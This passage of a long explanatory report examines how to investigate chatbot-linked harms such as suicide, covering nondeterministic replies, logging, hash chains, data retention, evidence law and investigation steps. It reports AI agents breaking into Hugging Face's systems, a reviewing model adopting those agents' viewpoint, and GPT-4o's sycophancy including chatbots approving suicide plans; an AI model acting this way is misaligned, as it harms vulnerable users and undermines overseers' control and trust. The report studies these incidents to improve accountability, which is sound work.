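In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. A chatbot's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the chips divide up their sums. The model's probabilities therefore shift very slightly depending on how busy the servers are. Usually this makes no difference, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical for the first 102 words and word pieces. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

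Once two replies to the same request differ by one word, that word becomes part of the input for the next, and the replies diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then in batches. The two replies to a request often matched for hundreds of word pieces before the first difference, but after it almost none matched at the same position.

Commercial chatbots normally run at temperatures above zero, where rounding also matters. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding has a negligible effect for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Reusing the same random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls the random picks but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

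So Tom might have received a different reply if fewer people had been using the chatbot that night. This does not excuse the company, because heavy traffic can only change the reply to an approving one if the model already has a real chance of giving such a reply.

### What exact repetition would cost

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a reply as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the input, s the seed, M the model and D the set-up of software and chips. T is a fixed list of choices about how to do the calculations, and B covers the other requests in the batch and similar temporary conditions. Engineers call a system batch-invariant if the reply y doesn't depend on B. The developer of such a system can reproduce any reply by recording x, s, M, D and T. The developer of an ordinary system would also have to record how the servers grouped Tom's request with other people's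 at every step.

Batch invariance slows a system down, though by less than it used to. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, producing 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *CoRun* (2026) reported that batch-invariant methods cut the number of words a server could produce by up to 74%. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reduced the time per word piece to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and a similar program. All these tests used open models on a small number of chips, so they don't show how much batch invariance would slow ChatGPT.

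A developer could also limit the slowdown by making only the conversations that matter exactly repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that in SGLang, a single request that needed exact repetition cut the speed of all 11 requests in its batch by more than half. Their system runs every request at normal speed, then checks only the replies that must be repeatable and redoes the parts that fail. The developer could turn on this checking when a classifier detects a crisis, but earlier replies in the conversation would still not be repeatable.

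As the section on reruns explained, most investigations need the spread of possible replies more than an exact repetition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also argues for studying that spread, and against deterministic systems. Exact repetition is more useful for testing the record. If the rerun matches the logged reply exactly, the record almost certainly includes everything that shaped the reply. If it doesn't match, the record is incomplete or wrong. Moore and colleagues had no such test, so they could only guess why GPT-4o's rerun differed from its original replies.

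Another test of whether the record is complete takes less computation. When the model writes a reply, the developer stores the probability of each word piece the model picked. Later, an investigator runs the model on the recorded input and the logged reply to recalculate those probabilities. Rounding will change them slightly, but a system prompt or memory note missing from the record should change many of them a lot.

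### Showing that nobody has changed the log

The company that keeps the log may also be the defendant, so the family will want to know that nobody has rewritten it. Engineers can make tampering detectable with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's.

A toy version starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry and keeps the last two digits. Someone at the company might later change the second entry from "Chatbot approves plan" to "Chatbot urges help".

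| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tom describes plan | 16 | 16 |
| Chatbot approves plan (changed to "Chatbot urges help") | 31 | 28 |
| Software flags reply | 35 | 14 |

The third fingerprint changes even though nobody touched the third entry, so an outsider needs only the last fingerprint to check a log of any length. The toy function gives the same result for any replacement with the same number of letters, which makes tampering easy to hide. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

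A chain that stays inside the company proves little, because whoever changes an entry can recalculate all the later fingerprints. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint every day to someone it doesn't control, such as an independent time-stamping service. This doesn't let the service read Tom's messages. If the company builds the chain from fingerprints of the messages rather than the messages themselves, it can later delete a message without breaking the chain.

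Even then, the chain protects only what the company wrote down. If the software recorded the wrong model version in June, the chain will preserve the error.

### How much space would it take?

Assume that Tom wrote 2,000 messages averaging 250 bytes, or about 45 words, and that the 2,000 replies averaged 1,500 bytes.

| Record | Assumed size | Total for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | 250 and 1,500 bytes each | 3.5 MB |
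| Reasoning text | 6,000 bytes per reply | 12 MB |
| Settings, scores, times and a list of what the input contained | 3,000 bytes per reply | 6 MB |
| Probabilities of 330 word pieces per reply | 4 bytes each | 2.6 MB |
| **Total** | | **about 24 MB** |

That is roughly the size of a few photographs. The estimate depends on the developer storing each text once and listing which texts went into each input. If the developer instead saved the full input for every reply, at up to 500,000 bytes each, Tom's history could take up 1 GB. If the conversations were spoken, 400 hours of compressed audio would take up about 6 GB.

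Storing 24 MB for each of 800 million users, at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, would cost about $4.6 million a year before backups. The real figure would be lower, because most people write far less than Tom did. For a company of OpenAI's size, cost is a poor reason not to keep text records. Privacy is a better reason, which the next section discusses.

### Proposals and standards

The idea of a recorder for machines that make decisions came from robotics. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. It would store the robot's internal states so that investigators could find out why it made a wrong decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds that the device should keep only the most recent data and overwrite the rest. An aircraft's flight recorder keeps about a day's worth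 of data, and a car's recorder sometimes keeps only 30 seconds.

A recorder that overwrites old data is suitable for a collision, whose causes usually lie in the minutes before it. But Tom's conversations lasted more than five months, and a recorder that kept only the last day would have lost message 3,620. The developer doesn't need to keep a full record of the chatbot's internal states, because an investigator who has the model and its input can recalculate them.

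The closest thing to a list for chatbots is one that Ezell and colleagues wrote for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases. They recommend that developers keep, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the filters and other software around it. Incident reports should state the exact version and, where these aren't sensitive, the temperature and seed. In severe cases, investigators should get secure access to the model in the same software environment as at the time of the incident. The list covers rerunning a reply well but includes less about what employees knew and decided, which is central to several of the lawsuits.

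Two formal logging standards are in draft. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version of an international draft, covers what a log entry can contain, how to time-stamp it and how to check it for tampering. The European draft *prEN 18229-1* builds on it to support the logging rules in the EU's AI Act. Where a harm is irreversible, it would require companies to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Neither standard was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), and CEN's listings give 2027 as the expected publication year for both.

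Both drafts have gaps as tools for establishing causation. The European draft defines traceability as the ability to verify from the logs that a system worked like the version the company put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A chatbot could pass that test and still have contributed to a death if the version on the market was sycophantic. Under the international draft, developers choose which events to log according to risk. If Tom's developer logged only exchanges that its classifier had flagged, the log might contain message 3,900 but not the harmless-looking replies that led up to it.

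No leading developer appears to have published a full list of what it records for each reply to an ordinary user. Only some details are public. OpenAI offers business customers compliance logs, and Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the matching logs. The *Raine* complaint reveals that OpenAI had risk scores for individual messages and images. None of this shows whether the company could reconstruct the exact input behind a particular reply from 2025.

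### Models that no longer run

Even a perfect record has limited use if nobody can run the model. ChatGPT stopped offering GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, but programmers were still to have access through the API (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI had scheduled the removal of one API version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", for four days later (OpenAI's *Deprecations*). As its name suggests, that version was meant to follow the one in ChatGPT, so outside researchers lost what was probably their closest substitute for the model at issue in many of the lawsuits. The replacement that OpenAI recommended, a version of GPT-5.1, can't substitute for it when rerunning a conversation.

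A developer can keep a copy of a model after retiring it. OpenAI defines a model as shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so the company may still have a copy. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's reason for retiring models, which is that the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

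An investigator only needs a copy that somebody can run for a few days, so the model doesn't have to stay publicly available. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2,000 GB, which would cost about $40 a month to store at the price assumed above, a trivial expense for a company that earns billions. But a promise to keep the model for the lifetime of the company could end in the middle of a lawsuit, so it would be safer to deposit a second copy with an independent body.

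Running archived weights also requires the right software. Before retiring a model, the developer could save a few hundred inputs with the replies and probabilities they produced, restore the archived copy on a separate machine, and check that it produces the same probabilities. Without this test, the developer may discover five years later that the archive depends on a program or chip that no longer exists.

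## How long should conversations be kept, who may see them, and what if they are missing?

Even if the model has been preserved, investigators can't rerun a conversation that nobody kept. Companies write their retention rules mainly for living users, so a conversation can be deleted before a dead user's family learns that it matters.

### What the companies keep

The table compares the rules for personal accounts in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). All three companies may keep some data longer for legal or security reasons.

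| Kind of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Gone, unless a human reviewer has read it (up to 3 years) |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | No period given | 72 hours |
| Flagged as dangerous or abusive | No separate period given | Messages up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | No separate period given |

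Character.AI, the companion app, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy*, a summary of the app's privacy policy, finds no maximum retention period. The lack of a maximum doesn't commit Character.AI to keeping anything, and the other three companies don't promise their users a minimum period either.

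The most important chats may be the most likely to be missing. Someone planning a suicide or an attack may use a temporary chat so that nobody finds it, or delete a saved one afterwards.

Between the second and seventh years after a flagged chat, Anthropic might still have a score showing that its software had detected danger, but not the messages, because it keeps the two for different periods. A court would then be unable to see how Claude replied. These longer retention periods apply only when the software flags a chat as violating Anthropic's usage policy, and a user who slowly becomes delusional may never violate that policy.

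Other copies survive in a form that a family may be unable to use. Chats that Google's reviewers have read are disconnected from the user's account. If a user allows Anthropic to train on their chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates this rule to October 2025.

### How long a claim takes

Adam Raine's parents and Suzanne Adams's estate each sued four months after the death. A survivor of the Florida State University shooting sued 16 months after the attack. These delays probably understate the problem, because families who look for a log and find nothing are less likely to sue. California generally allows two years for a claim over a death.

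Thirty days is therefore far too short to protect evidence that a user has deleted, and even 18 months, Google's default, can be too short. Tom died in June. Suppose his chatbot followed Google's default and his parents first contacted the company 16 months later, in October of the following year. Everything he had written before April of the year he died would be gone. Those early messages might have shown whether he or the chatbot first brought up suicide.

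### Why not keep everything?

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a stolen archive could expose them to blackmail. Users who know that the company keeps everything may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including those it might have persuaded to get help.

Very few logs will be evidence about a death. In the invented example from the section on risk, 400 people out of 800 million users, or one in two million, died each year within a week of an approving reply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep identifiable data only for as long as their purpose requires. Its right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim, but the remote chance of a claim would hardly justify keeping every user's deleted chats for years.

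But without the log, a family may have no way to show what the chatbot wrote, and the company can't show that the chatbot urged the user to get help.

A court order required OpenAI to keep nearly all users' chats for several months in 2025. The New York Times, which was suing the company over copyright, wanted them preserved as possible evidence. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* describes users' anger on learning that the company was storing chats they had deleted. The order covered most personal accounts but not the Enterprise and Edu versions, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

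OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. That October, the company wrote that it would still store some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. Allan Brooks's delusion and the deaths of Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg all fall within those months. If any of them deleted a chat during that period, a copy may have survived, and a court order in a lawsuit over the harm ought to count as a legal obligation.

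However, the order is a poor model for cases about harm. A newspaper looking for copies of its articles may need to search millions of people's chats, whereas Tom's parents need all of one person's chats. A court can protect their evidence by ordering the company to preserve a single account.

### Who reads the chats now?

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy. They say that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI faces this lawsuit over the review of too many chats while also facing others that allege it failed to act on what it knew about the Tumbler Ridge suspect.

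A company could address both complaints by telling users plainly when people may read their chats and by letting only trained staff read them. Google tells Gemini users that people review some chats and advises them not to enter confidential information, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to remember that advice.

### Selling the chats in a bankruptcy

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put the app up for sale, along with its users' conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The buyer would also get users' profiles, IP addresses and, for flagged users, risk scores. Forty-two attorneys general objected, partly because the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

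Many users had reason to expect more privacy than that. When consumer groups tested a chatbot posing as a therapist, its replies included a promise that anything they shared "stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). By contrast, the genetic-testing company 23andMe had warned customers since 2007 that it might sell their data along with the business, and that its privacy statement would bind the buyer. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted this when the company went bankrupt.

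On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder and denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. The chats will move with the app so that users can keep their histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

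Leaving out the minors' data protects their privacy, but evidence may be lost because the announcement doesn't cover what will happen to that data. The best-known claims against Character.AI concern children. If the company erases children's chats as it winds down, a family that discovers a problem in 2027 won't be able to examine them. The court could prevent this by ordering a sealed copy that nobody may sell or use for training.

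Adult users' chats will survive the sale of Character.ai, but claims based on them may become harder to bring. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract signed in November required a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. If the judge grants the order, a family might have to get the log from the buyer and seek compensation from what is left of the seller.

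### What families, coroners and researchers can obtain

Relatives usually get the log from the dead person's phone or computer, as Adam Raine's parents did. Without a password, they have to ask the company. Most US states have adopted a model law under which an executor can obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had consented, though other digital files are easier to get. It is unclear which rule covers a chatbot conversation, since the user was communicating with software, not another person.

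A family may have only part of the chat log, as in the dispute over Soelberg's. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that, according to Adams's estate, OpenAI declined to provide the full history. The excerpts Soelberg made public contain no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother, but other chats may. OpenAI might have had a reason to refuse, because Adams was not the account holder and her son also had a right to privacy. But withholding the only full log leaves the family guessing what it contains, even though the company can check every allegation against it.

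A lawsuit largely removes this imbalance, because each side can then demand relevant evidence from the other. But the family has to draft its complaint before it can demand that evidence. If an independent person read the log before any suit and told both sides whether the chatbot had discussed the harm, some families could avoid bringing a hopeless case.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom demand information from online services for a coroner investigating a child's death. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a way to make services preserve the child's data during the investigation. As passed, the 2023 act covers search engines and services where users encounter each other's content, so it may not apply to a chatbot that talks to each user separately. The preservation rule doesn't cover adults such as Tom, and it applies only after a death, when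 a temporary chat may already be gone.

Researchers have no general right to see chats and have mostly relied on people who donate their own. To compare Tom with similar users who survived, they would need to link chat logs to later medical or death records, which is impossible once a company has removed all identifying details from the logs. A trusted body could link the records and give researchers only the results, so that neither they nor the company would see both the names and the outcomes.

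### When evidence is missing in an American court

American courts expect anyone who reasonably anticipates a lawsuit to preserve the relevant evidence. A California appeal court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that this duty arises only when a lawsuit is probable or likely, not just possible. A letter from a family's lawyer would normally trigger the duty, but a high score from a safety classifier probably wouldn't, since over a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning and very few of them or their families will sue.

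If a party loses evidence it should have kept, the court may allow an adverse inference, letting jurors assume the evidence would have hurt that party. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it, such as letting jurors hear how the records were lost. The judge can allow an adverse inference only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. California's standard jury instructions also allow the inference only if the party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence.

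Families have the same duty. If Tom's parents plan to sue and then wipe his phone to give it to a cousin, the company can complain that they destroyed evidence. Closing his account could be just as damaging, since it may start the 30-day countdown.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 4, software is a product, and people can claim compensation for medically recognised damage to mental health. Chatbots already on the market by then stay under the old rules unless an update changes them so substantially that they count as new products.

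Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a family faced with thousands of technical log entries.

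Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut:

- If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

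The last presumption matters most in countries with a high standard of proof. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a claim is true, so a claimant whose claim is 60% likely to be true might lose without the presumption and win with it. The same claimant would win without it in a country where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

Developers have a strong argument against applying the directive to a chatbot's words. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A family could answer that a model that tends to approve of suicide plans is faulty software, even though the fault appears in its words. The court will probably take years to settle this.

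### One missing chat

Suppose that on 14 June, the day before he died, Tom deleted the conversation containing message 3,900. In his last note, he quotes the chatbot as calling his despair "a kind of clarity". The company's system permanently erases deleted chats after 30 days, so this one is due to be erased on 14 July.

In the simplest version, his parents find the note in August, and nobody has told the company about his death before then. The erasure was routine, so an American court would almost certainly not punish the company for it. Now suppose his sister had written to the company on 1 July to say that the family was going to sue. If an employee then forgot to stop the erasure, a federal judge could let the jury hear about the mistake. The judge could tell jurors to presume that the lost chat was unfavorable to the company only if the employee had let the erasure go ahead in order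 to get rid of the chat.

An adverse inference can change who wins on causation. Suppose a rerun shows that the chatbot approves of such plans 15% of the time, and jurors think there is a 60% chance that Tom would have lived without the approval, if he got one. Leaving the note aside, the chance that the chatbot caused his death is 15% × 60%, or 9%. If jurors presume that he got the approval, the chance is 60%, and his parents win on causation. But if jurors see only a 40% chance that an approval would have mattered, his parents lose even with the inference, because the inference covers what the chatbot wrote, not how Tom reacted.

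If Tom had lived in the EU and used a chatbot released after 9 December 2026, his parents would begin with the note and ask for the deleted chat and the company's test results. If the company still had them and defied a court order to disclose them, the court would presume a defect. The parents could then argue that suicide is a typical result of a chatbot approving of suicide plans. If the court agreed, it would also presume the causal link, which an American adverse inference leaves open. The company could still rebut that presumption, for example with evidence that Tom had finished his preparations before message 3,900.

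The parents would be worse off if the chat had been erased in July. Article 9 covers only evidence that the company has, so a routine erasure would not by itself trigger the presumption that applies when a company withholds evidence. The parents would have to show that proof was excessively difficult and that a defect and a causal link were likely. The company could argue that proof was difficult because Tom had deleted the chat himself and his motives were unclear, not because of technical complexity. A company that deletes records quickly may therefore be in a better position under the directive than one that keeps them and refuses to hand them over.

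### Middle courses

**User-held copies** leave the choice to the user. ChatGPT already lets people export their chats, and an exported file is safe if the company goes bankrupt. But hardly anyone in a crisis will think to make one, and relatives may not be able to open it. An export also lacks most of what a rerun requires, and someone could edit it unnoticed unless the company adds a fingerprint. A better version would let users name a person who may receive their chats if they die, which would also settle whether they consented. Apple and Google already offer this for other account data.

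With **sealed storage**, the company would keep a chat for a period instead of permanently deleting it, but no single organisation could read it. The company encrypts the chat and splits the key among, for example, itself, an independent archive and a privacy regulator, so that any two of them can recover the key but one alone can't. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. In a simplified example, suppose the key is 7 and a randomly chosen number is 3. Holder n gets the remainder when 7 + 3n is divided by 11, so the three shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first holder knows only that the key plus an unknown number leaves a remainder of 10, which fits every possible key from 0 to 10. Together, the first two holders can subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, add 11 to get 3, and subtract 3 from 10 to recover the key, 7.

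With such a system, a buyer of a bankrupt chatbot company could not read the sealed chats, because it would hold only one share. The chats OpenAI kept for the New York Times case have weaker protection, since the company's staff control access. But sealing can't protect chats that the app still displays or uses as memory, because the company's software must be able to read them. Users would also have to know that "delete" means "seal for two years", or they would feel as deceived as ChatGPT users did in 2025.

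**Preserving chats after a crisis flag** would affect far fewer people. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users are flagged for suicidal planning in a typical week and each crisis lasts ten weeks, the company would preserve the chats of about 6.2 million people a year (1.2 million × 52 / 10), less than 1% of its 800 million users. With 400 deaths a year following an approving reply, about one preserved log in 16,000 would be needed as evidence, compared with one in two million if the company kept everyone's.

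This option looks like the best of the three, especially if the company seals the copy and destroys it after three years unless someone has made a claim. The copy should include the whole history, not just the flagged messages. This option would still miss many cases. OpenAI's software gave Adam Raine's last image a self-harm score of 0%, and a flag for suicidal planning would not have caught Allan Brooks's belief in his formula. The company would also have an incentive to make its classifier less sensitive, since fewer flags would mean fewer records that a family could use against it. An outside auditor would have to test the classifier regularly on conversations that the company had not chosen.

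## How should a developer investigate a suspected harm?

Suppose the company acts on the letter that Tom's sister sends on 1 July and saves his conversations before its software erases them. It now holds most of the evidence on whether its chatbot contributed to his death, and it may soon be sued. A sound investigation would have nine steps: receive the report, freeze the records, build a timeline, rerun the key replies, commission a blinded review, look for similar conversations that ended without harm, grade the causal finding, correct the product, and report. Developers have little official guidance on how to do this. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU's draft code of practice asked for root-cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do it.

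### Receiving the report and freezing the records

The company should open a file as soon as a relative, doctor or police officer tells it that a user has come to harm, without waiting for evidence that the chatbot was to blame. US drug safety rules take this approach. They define an adverse drug experience as any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected events to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, but reporting an event does not count as admitting that the drug caused it.

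Drug regulators look for drugs with an unusually large share of one kind of report, and developers can do the same for chatbots. Suppose 40 of 1,000 harm reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 20 of 2,000 reports about its competitors. The share is 4% for the chatbot and 1% for its competitors, and that ratio of 4 would justify a closer look. But if a newspaper story about that chatbot and delusions prompted 30 of the 40 reports, excluding those 30 leaves 10 of 970, and the ratio falls to about 1. Such reports can suggest where to investigate, but they can't show how common a harm is or what caused it.

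Once the company has a file on Tom, it should stop all routine deletion of data related to his case. It should copy his whole account, the exact model and safety software he used, and any staff messages about him. This doesn't require leaving a dangerous model in service, since engineers can copy the model and replace it the same day.

### Who should investigate?

The people who approved the model's release or handled Tom's alerts should give evidence but not lead the investigation. Outside investigators would be more credible if the company gave them enough access.

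What an outside inquiry can find depends on the terms on which it is done, as a recent inquiry into a different kind of incident shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and published its own 37-page report on the same day as theirs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the agents reasoned before acting.

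OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any important removals. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to this control. One called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-accident investigators have.

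The criticism is fair, but the investigators did obtain better evidence than OpenAI first offered. They initially got two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limitations of this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. The second selection was better because it included agents whether or not they had joined the attack. The equivalent in a chatbot case is to select conversations by what the chatbot wrote rather than by whether the user died.

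Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Tom's case doesn't need a model to read the log, because on the earlier assumptions about message length it has about 630,000 words, which one person could read in 42 hours.

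METR proposes that investigators in such inquiries get more access than it received. It wants them to be able to run every model involved and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also accepts that a full investigation could take months. Agreeing on access in advance would save some of that time. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

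### Building the timeline

The investigators should put the log and outside evidence into a single timeline and note the source of every entry. Tom's might include these:

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 April | His phone is broken; he sleeps and eats better | Repair receipt; his sister's memory |
| 28 May | Message 3,620 calls his despair "a kind of clarity" | Log |
| 12 June | He confirms a dental appointment for July | Clinic's records |
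| 13 June, 11:41 p.m. | He describes his plan in message 3,899; safety software scores it 0.93 | Log; server records |
| 13 June, 11:42 p.m. | The chatbot approves in message 3,900; he answers within a minute | Log |
| 14 June, 9:10 a.m. | He cancels the appointment | Clinic's records |
| 15 June | He dies | Police report |

He had described the plan before he got the reply, so something else may have changed his mind between 12 June and the evening of the 13th, although the cancelled appointment looks like strong evidence that the reply did. The investigators should ask his sister and former wife about those two days in particular.

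Investigators should also check that the company's copy of the log is complete. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Tom's investigators could pick 100 messages from his phone, including screenshots and notifications, and look for each in the company's copy.

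Next, the developer reruns message 3,899 many times, both with the original text and with message 3,620 changed. The developer also gives the log to reviewers who don't know how the case ended.

### Finding people who got a different reply

The search for similar conversations is the step that only the developer can carry out on a large scale. The match should depend only on what the user and the chatbot wrote before the reply under investigation, since later messages may already reflect its effect. Suppose the company finds 600 other users who described a plan as definite as Tom's. The chatbot approved in 90 cases and did not in 510. A trusted body links the accounts to death records and reports these invented results:

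| Reply | Users | Died within a week | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of the plan | 90 | 3 | 3.3% |
| Did not approve | 510 | 6 | 1.2% |

If the difference is real and the groups don't otherwise differ, the probability that an approving reply was necessary for a death is at least (3.3 − 1.2) / 3.3, or about 65%. But there were only nine deaths, and if approval had no effect, at least three of them would still fall in the smaller group about 14% of the time. The result modestly supports the view that approval is dangerous.

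The table should exclude Tom's death, because the company searched for these users only after he had died. Including it would guarantee at least one death in the first row.

If the company has no death records, whether users return to the app is an unreliable measure of whether they survived. Most people who stop using a chatbot have lost interest or switched to another, and someone who got an approving reply might be more or less likely to switch. Comparing return rates could therefore suggest a difference in deaths where there was none.

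### Grading the finding

"The chatbot caused his death" is too broad to grade as a single claim. Investigators should answer separately whether Tom saw the reply, whether it was unsafe, how often the system produced such replies, and whether he would have lived if he had received a specified alternative. The evidence on the first three questions can be excellent even when the evidence on the last is poor.

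For the last question, each reviewer should give a probability, and the report should include all of them. If five reviewers say 35%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 70%, the middle estimate is 55%. The report should also list the evidence that would change the estimates, such as proof that Tom had completed his preparations by 12 June. "We can't tell" is an acceptable answer if the investigators have looked for the relevant evidence.

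### Correcting the product

The company shouldn't wait to establish that the chatbot caused the harm before correcting it. A court needs a probability above one half to award damages, but a 10% chance that replies approving of suicide plans kill people is reason enough to prevent such replies. Reruns can confirm within a day that the system gives them, and a rate of 15% is enough to justify the correction.

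OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a harmful change got through testing. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by the 27th it was clear that the model was too eager to please. The company changed the system prompt that night and restored the previous version over roughly the next two days.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial had liked it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

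The users' approval was poor evidence because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses to judge its trials. If training pushes a model too far towards responses that earn a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-ups will make the fault look like an improvement. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the numbers look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

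The account explains how the product went wrong but doesn't cover whether anyone was harmed. The update also can't explain the two best-known cases from that spring. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before its release, and Allan Brooks's delusion began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The version that OpenAI restored was probably the one Adam had used in his last days. Finding that a user never had a notoriously bad version therefore doesn't show that the version they used was safe.

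The episode also resembled an experiment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI changed their model and reversed the change within about five days. If sycophancy makes crises worse quickly, signs of suicidal planning should have risen after 25 April and fallen after the 29th. They could also have risen because people confided more in a friendlier chatbot, so researchers would need to find out what happened to those users. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

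### Candour and lawsuits

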